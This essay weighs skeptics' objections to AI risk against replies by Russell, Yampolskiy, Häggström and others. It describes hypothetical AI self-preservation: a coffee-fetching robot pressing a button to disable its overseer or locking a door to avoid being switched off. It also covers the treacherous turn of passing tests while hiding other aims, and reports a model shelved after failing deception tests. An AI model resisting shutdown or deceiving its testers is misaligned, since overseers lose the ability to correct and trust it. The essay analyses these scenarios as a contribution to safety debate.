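But Torres describes how machines get their goals in the same terms that skeptics complain about. People must "load" the right values into the system. A car told only to reach the airport as quickly as possible might deliver its passenger covered in vomit, so someone would also have to load instructions not to make the passenger sick, run anyone over or cut through farm fields. A superintelligence with the simple goal of making paperclips will "simply do what it's told". Baum cites this reply as a correction, but a skeptic could quote it as evidence that AI-risk writers imagine a machine with one assigned goal.

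None of the three authors denies that the danger argument assumes a programmed goal. Häggström denies that it assumes a programmed *drive*, which is different, and the other two mainly address malice and feelings.

### Pinker's food processor

The programmed-goal objection itself came up a few months after Baum's paper. In January 2019 Torres attacked *Enlightenment Now* again in Salon. Pinker replied in a letter that the biologist Jerry Coyne posted on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, as *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (2019).

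Pinker grants that a system designed only to make paperclips might wreak havoc, but says this is why nobody would implement a machine with "the single goal of making paperclips". He argues that no complex technology pursues one goal regardless of the consequences, and that even his food processor has a safety guard. He adds that a machine with a single goal would be artificial but not intelligent. He also accuses people who warn about AI of the trick of imagining an outlandish technology without obvious safeguards and then announcing that it needs them.

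Häggström answered the same day he read the letter, or soon after, in *Some notes on Pinker's response to Phil Torres* (2019) (Torres was publishing under that name). He thinks Pinker can keep believing that this kind of catastrophe is easy to avoid only because he has shielded himself from the literature on AI risk. That literature suggests that aligning an AI's goals with ours well enough to avoid catastrophe is difficult and "filled with subtle obstacles and traps". Häggström names some works that explain why, but does not give the reasons in the post.

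Pinker and Häggström are mostly answering different questions. Pinker asks whether anyone would choose to build the paperclip machine, and Häggström asks whether people trying to avoid building something like it would succeed. Both could be right, since people sometimes build things that fail in ways nobody intended, as when a bridge collapses.

The food processor is a favorable example for Pinker because its designers knew what a blade does to fingers. Additional goals and guards protect only against dangers that somebody thought of or that the system has learned to avoid. Torres's airport passenger can add three more instructions and still omit one that matters. So "no one would give it a single goal" is less reassuring than it sounds, because a machine with ten goals can still ignore something people care about.

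Pinker has a better argument in his 2018 article, where he says that engineers develop AI incrementally, test it before they use it and keep adjusting it. Testing could spare them from needing a complete list of human values in advance if it reveals bad goals while a system is still weak, but they can't rely on it if a capable system can pass the tests and still have other aims. This is the dispute between Goertzel and Bostrom over the "sordid stumble" and the "treacherous turn", which Baum says is still open. Häggström's verdict that Pinker underrates the difficulty depends partly on how that dispute is resolved. He has a stronger case when he says that Pinker has not engaged with the reasons for thinking the task is hard.

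### A skeptic among the correctors

Baum allows that people other than skeptics may also spread misinformation. He wants to stay largely neutral about which claims are true, and he notes that people who expect superintelligence can have personal reasons for believing in it. His example is the researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who says his main goal since about the age of 15 has been to build an AI smarter than himself and then retire.

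One of the seven works that Baum cites as attempts to "set the record straight" is by a skeptic. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kelly argues that the fear of an AI takeover rests on five assumptions that have no evidence. He says the most common misconception is that intelligence is a single scale on which machines will climb past humans, whereas he thinks it consists of many kinds of thinking that vary separately. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but this does not place squirrels above or below us. Baum cites the essay as a reply to misinformation about the "dimensionality of intelligence", and the people it corrects are those worried about superintelligence.

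Including Kelly's essay makes the list fairer, but it also creates problems. Muehlhauser's article, also among the seven works, corrects three people, one of whom is Kelly. *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, uses Kelly's essay as an example of arguments against superhuman AI that "don't seem convincing". Kelly also maintains that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept and that neither humans nor AI systems have general-purpose minds, which is close to Pinker's view that AGI is barely coherent. So Baum treats Pinker's one-sentence statement as clearly false but cites Kelly's long defense of a similar idea as a correction.

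The seven works are better described as contributions to a debate than as corrections. Baum's two categories allow for this, since he expects much of the debate to be unresolved. But readers will not find established facts about AI goals in the works he cites.

### Loosemore's complaint about the "myths"

Another weakness of lists of misconceptions is that their authors decide which of their own side's statements count. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, had already complained about this. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), he argues that the famous disaster stories all assume one kind of machine, which he calls "Canonical Logical AI". This machine stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements, scores possible states of the world and acts to get the highest expected score.

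He contrasts this with a design in which a great many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy a large number of weak constraints at once. The system's motives would be spread through it in the same way, so no single goal statement could ruin everything by being wrong. Loosemore remarks that nobody has built a machine of the logical kind with anything near human ability, while about seven billion examples of the other kind exist, namely people. (This is less comforting than he suggests, given what people have done to one another.)

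His quotations support the charge that AI-risk writers have assumed programmed goals. Muehlhauser's FAQ for MIRI describes a superintelligence "programmed to maximize human happiness" that might find it easier to rewire people to enjoy sitting in jars. In a 2012 chapter, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm compare superintelligence to a "precise, instruction-following genie" that recognizes only exact specifications of rules and values. Muehlhauser also wrote one of the corrections that Baum cites.

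But one of Loosemore's quotations describes a danger that does not depend on a hand-written goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI imagined programmers who train a neural network to recognize smiling human faces and build its judgments into an AI's motives. The AI behaves well at first, but once it is powerful enough, it fills the galaxy with tiny smiley faces, because the network classifies those as smiling faces too. Nobody writes down a definition of happiness, and the fatal mistake is in what the network learned. Yudkowsky published a version of this well-known argument as early as 2008.

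Loosemore returned to the subject in an online reply to a list of eleven "myths about the AI risk thesis" that a defender of the thesis had posted. He grades each item, and only one gets "ACCURATE". His best-documented complaint is about the alleged myth that people who warn about AI are certain it will doom us. According to the list, they claim only that the probability is too high to ignore. Loosemore quotes Omohundro, who wrote in 2008 that an AI "will resist being turned off" and will try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. This is much stronger than the list's summary, but it isn't a prediction of certain doom, because Omohundro's sentence begins "Without special precautions".

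Another supposed myth on the list is that AI-risk writers imagine a machine too stupid to know what people are asking for. The author says that a powerful AI will know what we meant, and asks why it should care. Loosemore marks this "WRONG" and points to his 2014 paper. He has a case about what people have written, since a genie that recognizes only precise specifications does not sound like one that knows what we meant.

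Loosemore's argument about the machines themselves is weaker. He says that any truly intelligent system would know that its reasoning can go wrong, so if its makers told it that its plan was a horrible mistake, it would have to take that as evidence of an error. A system that replied "I don't care" would be contradicting itself, and he predicts that it would notice this and redesign itself to be safe. This is a version of the claim that an intelligent system would revise a bad goal.

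But evidence can't refute a goal the way it can refute a conclusion. A machine could learn what its makers had wanted without wanting it too, just as a con artist can understand his victim's wishes without sharing them. The contradiction therefore arises only if the machine's goals already include doing what its makers intended. Loosemore does point out something odd when he asks why a machine instructed to check with its programmers first would rewire their brains before asking them. But Yudkowsky's example was an instruction to maximize the programmers' satisfaction, which rewiring their brains would achieve.

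Loosemore could be wrong about how a superintelligence would behave and still be right about what its critics were reading. The second point matters more for Baum's purposes, because anyone can now check a claim about what people have written.

### Warnings and refutations

Baum devotes most of his paper to remedies, and he thinks preventing misinformation works better than correcting it. He describes experiments in which people read a story about a fire caused by volatile chemicals and then learned that there had been no such chemicals. They accepted the correction but kept citing the chemicals as the cause. Baum also warns that simply saying "X is false" can strengthen people's belief in X, particularly if they are paying little attention.

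Two of Baum's remedies deal with the content of a false claim. The first is inoculation, which means warning people about the claim before they hear it and explaining what is wrong with it and perhaps why others spread it. The second is refutational text, a detailed account of why a claim is wrong, what is true instead and why. A meta-analysis found this to be the most effective way to correct students' misconceptions about science. It takes time and attention, so he recommends it for classrooms and scholarly debate more than for television.

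These methods suit claims already shown to be false, such as the mistaken beliefs that science teachers correct in their students. Suppose a lecturer inoculates a class by saying, "You will hear that the case for AI risk assumes a machine with a programmed goal, and this is a myth." A student who then reads about the instruction-following genie will conclude that the lecturer was careless or dishonest. If the objection later turns out to be good, the lecturer will have taught the whole class to ignore it.

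Explaining why people spread a claim is riskier still. Baum suggests that a warning about the "no AGI projects" claim might include the motives behind it, and he offers Torres's theory that Pinker is protecting his story of progress through science and technology. But Baum had acknowledged in his earlier paper that nobody had documented Pinker's motives, so the warning would correct a false claim with an unproven one. Pinker also speculates about motives in his letter, where he says that his own book threatens Torres's career.

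Baum also proposes damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, and suggests the message "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI". He cites an experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, who sent letters to a random group of US state legislators warning that a bad rating from fact-checkers could harm them. Those legislators were less likely to make false statements afterward. Fact-checkers can rate a claim about how many AGI projects exist, but not one about what engineers will build in twenty years, and punishing people for taking the unpopular side of that question would discourage the research needed to answer it. Baum recognizes some of this, since he recommends the tactic only in selected cases and warns that critics can get a reputation for trying to restrict free speech.

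Detailed refutation works better when the claim is in dispute, because its author must state the objection and give reasons against it. Readers can then judge those reasons and have a chance to notice if the refutation fails. None of the replies that Baum cites on the structure of AI goals refutes the programmed-goal objection in this way, and neither does Häggström's 2019 post. Anyone refuting it properly would have to admit that AI-risk writers often described programmed goals, and then show that the argument holds without them.

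### Filing the test statement

The test statement is "The danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal, and nobody would build that." Anyone can check the first half today by reading the texts, and it is partly true. Muehlhauser, Torres and others wrote about machines with assigned goals, while Yudkowsky's smiley-face story depends on a learned goal. Because the statement is partly true, it does not belong with the claim that there are no AGI projects.

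The second half is a prediction about what engineers will do, and Baum's scheme classifies it as a claim that may later prove false. It would be misinformation if someone eventually built such a machine. The opposite prediction, that someone will build one, belongs in the same category because it may also prove false, so the classification does not favor either side.

Some skeptics make a related claim that does count as clearly false, which is that AI-risk writers think a machine would resist being switched off only if someone programmed it to. Häggström corrected this claim after the Brussels meeting. Omohundro had already rejected that view in 2008, when he wrote that such behaviors would occur "not because they were programmed in at the start" but because of the nature of goal-driven systems. Skeptics who make this claim are misinforming their audience, but they could reasonably ask how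 far today's AI systems are goal-driven in Omohundro's sense.

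## Stuart Russell's division into denial, deflection and quick fixes

The replies Baum cites mostly assume that someone programs the machine's goal. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a well-known AI textbook, makes that assumption central to his argument. He holds that AI researchers have given machines fixed objectives since the field began, and that this practice would make very capable machines dangerous. When a skeptic says that nobody would build a machine with a programmed goal, Russell answers that AI researchers do so all the time.

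He made the case for general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019), which also sorts the objections he has met.

### Three kinds of "but"

Russell writes that when technical audiences first hear about AI risk, they respond with thoughts that begin "But, but, but...". Yampolskiy's survey *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), which borrows from Russell's lists, quotes the passage where Russell divides these thoughts into three kinds. Denial is the claim that the problem isn't real. Deflection is the claim that it is real but people shouldn't try to solve it, because they can't, because other things matter more, or because it is best not to mention it. The third kind is the "oversimplified, instant solution", which starts with "can't we just".

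Russell expects some people to regret their denials. One such denial is that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world, so superhuman AI is nothing to worry about. Other denials come from serious people, such as a panel of AI researchers whose 2016 report said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. In his 2017 essay *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell compares this to a bus driver who heads for a cliff and assures the passengers that the bus will run out of gas first. He also recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The story is a good warning against confident claims of impossibility, though it doesn't show which of them are wrong.

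Russell also counts as denial Kevin Kelly's argument that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase, while Baum cites that argument as a correction. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a 2019 article based on a chapter of the book, Russell answers that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people. By Kelly's reasoning, then, humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees, but that does little to help the chimpanzees. The reply is strong because it doesn't require measuring intelligence on a single scale.

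Two objections in the 2017 essay fit the description of deflection. One is that nobody can control research. Russell replies that biologists did so at a 1975 meeting in Asilomar, California, when they decided not to genetically engineer humans. The other is that talking about risk might be bad for funding. Russell replies only by naming nuclear power, tobacco and global warming.

"Deflection" is a loaded word for some of the views Russell puts under it. He describes people who deflect as thinking there are more important things to focus on "than the end of civilization". But someone who thinks that catastrophe is possible but very unlikely can sensibly put present harms first. A reviewer of the book did roughly this in Physics Today's *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype*, complaining that too many people write about superintelligence when algorithmic injustice is more pressing.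 Russell can dispute the reviewer's estimate of the risk, but calling the view a deflection doesn't show that the estimate is wrong.

Russell is less critical of the instant solutions. He says some are as regrettable as the worst denials, but others "perhaps by accident, come closer to identifying the true nature of the problem."

### Leaving out the bad goals

The "proposed simple solutions" in the 2017 essay correspond to quick fixes. One is to switch the machine off, but Russell says a superintelligent machine would have thought of that. Another is to have humans and AI work in teams, which he says assumes the problem is already solved, since teammates need compatible goals.

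Two more are close relatives of the programmed-goal objection:

- **"Just don't put in 'human' goals like self-preservation."** This turns the claim that drives appear only if someone programs them in into advice. Russell answers that a coffee-fetching robot doesn't need to mind dying. It will avoid dying because "it is hard to fetch the coffee if you are dead".
- **"Instead of putting objectives into the AI system, just let it choose its own."** Russell answers that the machine would need some criteria for choosing, and those criteria are objectives too. Someone still has to get them right. "We need to steer straight, not remove the steering wheel."

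The essay also includes the hope that smarter machines will have better goals, as smarter people supposedly do. Russell sees little evidence that this is true of people and no reason it would carry over to machines. In the 2019 article he adds that making a self-driving car a better driver won't make it start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17.

Russell is judging these as engineering proposals. The trouble with "leave out self-preservation" is that it wouldn't work, not that it misquotes anyone. He does accuse people of misreading when he thinks they have. He says skeptics misstate the case when they think the worry depends on superintelligence being imminent, and he quotes Bostrom to prove it. Gardels, in *Human-Compatible AI*, reports that Russell objected to a "strawman" account of alignment in one of Gardels's essays. So it is significant that Russell doesn't make the same complaint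 about programmed goals.

Russell's classification does change, however. In slides for a 2017 conference, Russell (2017) put the advice against building in self-preservation under "Reasons not to pay attention", next to the worry about funding. The essay calls it a simple solution. The 2019 article doesn't use the three-part division, and treats the same idea, as expressed by Pinker and Yann LeCun, as one of the arguments people use to play down the risk. The classification probably varies because the idea can be used both to advise engineers ("Don't build in a survival instinct") and to reassure the public, as in LeCun's version, that AI systems won't have such instincts unless people build them in.

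Russell gives the same reply each time, but he slightly overstates it in the 2019 article, where he says that drives such as self-preservation will arise as subgoals of "any objective we do build in". A machine whose only objective is to be off by noon has no reason to stay on after noon. Russell himself proposes a machine that lets people switch it off, so he can't mean literally any objective. The claim is more plausible for ordinary open-ended tasks, which is closer to what Bostrom says.

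### The standard model

Russell calls the usual way of building AI the "standard model". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) explains that early researchers considered imitating human thought but chose instead to judge a machine's intelligence by how well its actions are likely to serve its objectives. People define the objectives and "the machine does the rest". For example, a route planner gets a destination and a cost to minimize, and a reinforcement learning system gets a reward function and learns behavior that earns a high total. Statistics, economics and control theory work in much the same way.

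The standard model covers more than the machine in the paperclip story. An objective can combine thousands of considerations, as long as it specifies how to trade them off. Pinker's food processor, which has a guard as well as a blade, would pass his test of not pursuing one goal regardless of the consequences. But a machine that weighed chopping against injured fingers could still belong to the standard model. Russell worries that the objective will leave something out.

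Some tasks can be defined completely. For example, the designer of a backgammon program can set the reward at zero until the game ends and then at a number between -192 and 192, depending on the result and the stakes. Nobody can do this for a machine that acts in the world at large, so Russell calls the standard model "a mistake". A skilled system will sacrifice whatever its objective leaves out. The delivery network, for example, was scored only on speed and cost, so it sacrificed quiet.

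In the 2022 essay, Russell writes that an AI's objectives "will be ones that we ourselves have inserted", and that nobody needs to imagine a machine that becomes conscious and invents its own. A skeptic who accuses him of assuming programmed goals has therefore read him correctly, and disagrees with him about whether that assumption is true of AI.

Russell's main current example is social media. Companies told their algorithms to maximize clicks or viewing time. According to Russell, the algorithms learned to change users' preferences, because people with more predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, summarizing the book to introduce a podcast interview with him, cautions that nobody can be sure how much damage this has done. Still, the example answers the claim that no sensible engineer would build such a system, because a sensible person could choose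 the objective, which was an ordinary business measure.

### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's remedy rests on principles that 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe* gives as follows:

1. The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences.
2. The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are.
3. The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behavior.

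Russell and his colleagues turned these into a kind of mathematical problem called an assistance game. A human and a robot act together and get the same reward, but only the human knows what earns it. The robot starts with a probability for each possible set of preferences and revises the probabilities as it watches and talks with the human.

A robot that is uncertain about what its owner wants can have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Suppose a household robot is thinking of throwing out a pile of old papers. It believes there is a 60% chance that its owner would be glad, which is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the owner would be upset, which is worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot instead announces its plan and leaves the switch within reach, the owner will stop it in the bad case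 and let it go ahead in the good one. This has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, the highest of the three.

More generally, if *U* is the unknown value of the plan to the owner, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], where E is the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never less than the better of E[*U*] (acting) and 0 (switching off). It is exactly equal when the robot is already certain of *U*, so in that case the robot gains nothing from keeping its off switch.

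The result depends on how the owner uses the switch. If the owner presses it at random half the time, waiting is worth only 1 point and the robot should go ahead without asking. Russell lists human irrationality among the open problems. He points out that a machine watching someone lose at chess might conclude that the player wanted to lose. People's preferences also change, and a machine could learn to mold them into something easier to satisfy. A person who wants to take over the world could also "remove the safety catch".

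Uncertainty alone also doesn't help. Russell notes that a machine with no way to learn more about what people want might as well average over the possibilities and pursue the result as a fixed objective. In the example, a robot that couldn't consult its owner would throw out the papers for an expected gain of 2 points.

Russell himself proposes to build a machine with a single programmed goal, which some skeptics say nobody would do. In the 2017 essay he says that the robot should always have "the fixed objective of optimizing reward for the human". His machine differs from the paperclip maximizer because its goal refers to something outside the machine, which it has to keep learning about.

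### Does the standard model fit trained systems?

Programmers do not write a final goal into a language model, so it isn't obvious that Russell's diagnosis applies to the leading systems of 2026. He came close to this question in the 2020 80,000 Hours interview, when he said that two popular kinds of reinforcement learning agent "don't even have a representation of the objective at all". The reward signal is part of the training process, and the finished agent can't assess whether its objective is wrong because it has never had access to it. He concluded that the agent is "just an optimizer of that objective."

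The first part of this is right, and skeptics should welcome it, but the conclusion doesn't follow so easily. Training favors behavior that scored well in the situations that came up in training. How the system behaves elsewhere depends on what it learned, which might be something that only correlated with the reward. Yudkowsky's smiley-face story illustrates this kind of mistake, and MIRI's worry about inner alignment is the general version. The standard model therefore describes how developers train systems better than it describes the systems they end up with.

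When developers train a model on people's judgments of its answers, they are learning about human preferences from human behavior, as Russell's third principle recommends. But Russell says the main difference between his approach and the standard one is that information about preferences keeps reaching the machine at "run-time", while it is working. With human feedback, much of that information arrives during training. Users can still correct a finished model or answer its questions, but the method doesn't guarantee that the model will treat a correction as evidence about what they want. Current systems fall somewhere between the standard approach and Russell's, and only tests can show how much they defer to people when it matters.

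Russell has also called current AI systems "human imitators", according to Finviz's 2026 report *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'*. He noted a danger of imitation in the 2017 essay. A robot that watches people in the morning can learn that they want coffee, but "we do not want the robot to want coffee!" A system trained to imitate human writing might likewise pick up a concern for its own survival, since people constantly write about theirs. The advice to leave out human goals would then be hard to follow, because the training data is full of them. LeCun would also be wrong that someone must build such drives in, though for a different reason from the one Russell gives.

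Russell might reply that newer systems are moving back toward his picture. In a February 2026 interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), he described reasoning models as language models combined with classical algorithms that work systematically through many possible steps. Such a search needs a way to score the options, and the score would be an objective in his sense. This description fits some systems, but many reasoning models have no separate search program. They learn through rewards to write out long chains of reasoning, so the score is again part of training. Russell also predicted in 2022 that AI would return to modular systems built on logic and probability, though he admitted that many disagreed. The leading systems are still large trained networks.

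Russell hasn't changed his diagnosis. In late September 2026, after tests showed that a model was deceptive, OpenAI shelved its planned release as GPT-6.1 Astra. "I think it's about time," Russell said in The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. According to a Ukrainian summary of the interview, InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026), he again explained the danger through the standard model, in which a person sets a goal, such as winning at chess or getting to the airport, and the system adopts it. He also said he regrets using the term "alignment" for goals, a usage he traces to 2014, because people now think the only solution is a machine that knows exactly what we want, which he considers unattainable.

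The shelved model is good evidence that developers can end up with behavior they don't want, but weaker evidence for Russell's explanation. OpenAI presumably didn't make deception an objective. Training may have rewarded results that deception helped to produce, which would fit the standard model well. Or the model may have learned a habit or aim that no reward described, as MIRI fears. The failed deception test is compatible with both explanations. Russell's proposal that governments certify AI models before release, as they do airliners, makes sense in either case.

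### The test statement under Russell's headings

A skeptic might object that the danger argument assumes a machine with one programmed goal, and that nobody would build such a machine. Russell would accept the first claim as a description of his own argument, as long as "one goal" can include an objective with many parts. He would classify the second as denial, since it is a reason to think the problem isn't real, and would reply with facts about how the field works. If the skeptic added that engineers should therefore leave the bad goals out, Russell would classify that as a quick fix.

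Russell's reply is strong against people who think only a fool would give a machine a fixed objective. It is much weaker against critics who say that developers write objectives for training and that the finished model may not pursue them. These critics may still think AI is dangerous. MIRI, for example, makes a similar argument and is more alarmed than Russell. His headings cover people who doubt the problem, want to leave it alone or think it is easy, but not people who accept the danger and think he has explained it wrongly.

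## Yampolskiy's two surveys of AI-risk skepticism

Russell sorted the objections he had met into three broad kinds. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, tried to collect every objection. His 2021 survey, *AI Risk Skepticism*, expanded earlier lists by Alan Turing, Baum, Russell and the web developer Maciej Cegłowski into what he believes is the first taxonomy of objections to AI risk. Two years later he published a longer survey with Vemir Ambartsoumean, an independent researcher.

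Neither survey has an entry for the programmed-goal objection, but together they list nearly every claim people make under that name, usually with a reply of a sentence or two.

### Denial and skepticism

Yampolskiy adapts his vocabulary from the dispute over climate change. He defines AI risk denial as denial, dismissal or unwarranted doubt that contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk. He calls it pure denialism to deny the risks of existing systems. For superintelligence he thinks "skepticism" is the fairer word, because the evidence is weaker and nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet. By this rule, someone who raises the programmed-goal objection against warnings about superintelligence is a skeptic, not a denier.

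The consensus in Yampolskiy's definition of denial is mainly among people who work on AI safety, though he says it extends further, and people who thought the danger imaginary would seldom choose that work. He doesn't treat agreement as evidence when it favors the skeptics. When they say that most AI researchers aren't worried, he disputes the claim and adds that even if every mathematician believed 2 + 2 = 5, they would still be wrong. That is true, but it applies equally to the consensus in his definition.

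The 2023 survey, by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, distinguishes denialists from skeptics differently. Denialists dismiss the dangers, while skeptics accept that AI could do harm, doubt how much, and want more research. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy approve of the skeptics' attitude and call it informed. But their conclusion drops the distinction, repeating Yampolskiy's 2021 advice to "call-out instances of AI risk denialism" with "skepticism" in place of "denialism".

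### Types of skeptic

Yampolskiy describes six types of skeptic before he turns to arguments. Some are outsiders with no training in AI safety. Others are "wrong experts", AI researchers who specialize in another part of the field, and he compares them to an expert on cement giving advice about emergency exits. Some, like Shermer, are professional skeptics who belong to skeptics' organizations. Some haven't read the literature, and some have a bias or a conflict of interest, such as a salary that depends on building AI.

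The remaining type, "Skeptics of Strawman", matters most for the programmed-goal objection. These skeptics know some of the literature but understand it poorly or have seen only its weaker arguments, so they find the case for AI risk easy to dismiss. Yampolskiy also uses the name for people who find a weakness in one route to dangerous AI and conclude that there is nothing to fear.

The first fault is a misreading, but the second need not involve one, because a critic can describe an argument accurately, refute it and then conclude too much. For example, a critic who shows that nobody writes final goals into modern systems has ruled out one source of danger, and errs only in saying there are no others. Critics aren't always to blame for having met only the weaker arguments. Muehlhauser's FAQ and Torres's articles describe machines with assigned goals, so someone who learned about AI risk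 from them met that version of the argument.

All six types explain why someone is wrong, and none describes a person who has read the best work on AI risk and still has good reasons for doubt. Yampolskiy seems to think such people are rare, since he says it is difficult for a sharp mind to study that literature and remain unconvinced. He nevertheless calls skeptics smart and ethical, and he credits the skeptics of early AI with making researchers' forecasts more sober. He also declares that he has conflicts of interest, since he would benefit from his field flourishing and, as a human, from not being exterminated by AI. Like Baum's distinction between intellectual and politicized skepticism, the six types are limited because they describe speakers rather than arguments.

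### Thirty-six objections

Yampolskiy sorts the arguments separately, into 36 entries in six classes:

| Class | Entries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Priorities | 5 | Superintelligence is too far off to worry about |
| Technical | 13 | AI can't be conscious |
| AI safety | 5 | Nobody can do safety research until superintelligence exists |
| Ethical | 4 | Smarter beings deserve to win |
| Biased | 6 | Talk of risk could cost the field its funding |
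| Miscellaneous | 3 | Regulation will prevent any problems |

One of the miscellaneous entries is a catch-all for other arguments, and Yampolskiy leaves 25 more objections for future work. The classes don't follow one principle, since most group objections by subject but "biased" is a judgment of the people who make them. The technical class, which contains most of the pieces of the programmed-goal objection, implies no verdict. An objection in that class could be correct, so much depends on whether Yampolskiy's replies are good.

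Yampolskiy's first survey lists, among the technical objections, the claim that an AI as capable as the warnings assume would have enough common sense to understand what people want. Yampolskiy replies that an AI could be a very powerful optimizer and still not share humanity's goals. He cites work on the orthogonality thesis but doesn't explain how a system could understand people's wishes and not act on them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy address this in the 2023 survey, where they say that knowing what people really want can be different from doing it. This reply is better because it accepts the skeptic's premise, but it leaves open whether training tends to produce systems that do both.

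**Benevolence.** Yampolskiy's ethical class includes the hope that superintelligent machines will be kind, as people supposedly became kinder with civilization, and that they won't develop goals that nobody explicitly programmed into them. He answers that the orthogonality thesis shows superintelligence doesn't imply benevolence, but he doesn't reply separately to the part about programming. If the thesis is true, it is a good answer to the claim that intelligence guarantees kindness, but not to the claim that kindness is merely likely, since the thesis is about which minds are possible. One of the two works he cites for the thesis is a paper he wrote with Miller and Häggström, whose title describes an AI modifying its utility function "in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis".

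**Reprogramming.** Another technical objection, which Yampolskiy takes from Kevin Kelly, is that people can reprogram an AI if they don't like what it does. Yampolskiy replies that this is as hard as switching the AI off. He answers skeptics who think switching it off is easy by pointing to computer viruses, which he regards as malevolent AIs of very low ability. The comparison works for software that has already copied itself to many machines, but it is less convincing for a system that a company runs in its own data centers and can retrain when it likes. The relevant answer there is Bostrom's argument that a system's current goals may lead it to resist having them changed, but Yampolskiy doesn't use it.

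Some skeptics say that people can keep AI as a tool, like GPS navigation, and never build independent agents. Yampolskiy replies that the line between tools and agents is fuzzy and will probably shift as tools gain abilities. This was a good forecast, since companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks on their own. But it doesn't show that a tool is impossible, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most worried researchers, is trying to build something like one. Fortune (2026) reports that his team is working on a "Scientist AI" that would give truthful answers and have no goals of its own, which he argues would make it far less prone to hidden agendas. The skeptics' idea has thus become a safety proposal, but Bengio thinks it requires deliberate research.

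### Kruel's argument from the market

The best of these arguments comes from the blogger Alexander Kruel, who wrote in 2013 that an AI is the product of research and development, and that each new generation has to be better than other products at understanding and doing what humans mean if it is to get out of the laboratory and succeed on the market. Yampolskiy lists this as "An AI is not Pulled at Random from the Mind Design Space". The title refers to an argument made by people who worry about AI, that few possible minds would care about humans, so a new one probably wouldn't. Kruel objects that engineers don't choose minds at random.

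Yampolskiy replies that being better doesn't mean being perfect or even great, and that almost all existing software is evidence of poor development. This addresses Kruel's claim directly, and buggy products do sell. But a bug usually makes a program crash or give a wrong result, and rarely makes it pursue some other aim skillfully, as the danger argument requires. Kruel could accept that most software is bad and still expect it to fail in the ordinary ways.

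Bostrom's "treacherous turn" would be a stronger reply, because laboratories and customers can select only for what they notice. The market can also reward the wrong thing, as it may have done with the social media algorithms that Russell describes.

Kruel's argument doesn't depend on anyone writing a goal into the machine. It is as much a reason to expect good behavior from a learned system as from a programmed one, so a skeptic who had to abandon the programmed-goal objection could still use it.

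### LeCun on drives

The entry closest to the programmed-goal objection is the claim that drives for self-preservation and control "Have to be Programmed In". Yampolskiy illustrates it with a Facebook post by Yann LeCun, then the company's head of AI research. LeCun wrote that evolution gave people the desire to control resources and influence others, and that there is no reason to build such drives into AI. He also considered the reply that the drives would appear anyway as subgoals, so that a robot sent for coffee might destroy everything in its path. He answered that engineers would have to be extremely talented, but stupid and careless enough to leave out obvious safeguards, to build that robot.

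Yampolskiy replies in one sentence that the objection dismisses research, meaning Omohundro's, indicating that such drives do appear for "game theoretic and economic reasons". He names the research without explaining it, and he answers only the title of his own entry. LeCun had already addressed the subgoal argument in the passage Yampolskiy quotes. LeCun's main point was that competent engineers would guard against dangerous subgoals, and Omohundro's work doesn't settle whether they would.

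A fuller argument took place on Facebook in 2019, after LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a toy model in which a robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off before it gets the coffee, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the reward is 1 and the chance of being switched off is *p*, ignoring the button is worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing it is worth 1. The robot therefore presses the button however small *p* is, although nobody gave it a survival instinct.

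Zador objected that attacking people is a bad plan in the real world because they would retaliate. Russell answered that he was only describing the model as he had defined it. That is fair, but it means the model proves only that self-protection can arise without anyone programming it, not how often it would.

LeCun replied that engineers would put safeguards into the objective, and in the model this works. If pressing the button carries a penalty of 2, pressing it is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the robot doesn't press it. But if the robot can also lock the kitchen door to keep the person out, and nobody thought to penalize that, locking the door is worth 1. The robot then locks the door, and nobody can switch the robot off. Zador had similarly suggested that an all-powerful robot could put a force field around its off switch instead of killing everyone. Russell said that researchers were trying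 to avoid this too.

LeCun expected engineers to fill such gaps as they found them, and noted that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that this supported his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into an extremely powerful system. Both were right about Facebook, which made the mistake and then changed course, but the case doesn't show whether there would be time to correct a much more capable system. Bengio, who moderated, suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept. Perhaps LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, and Russell was not.

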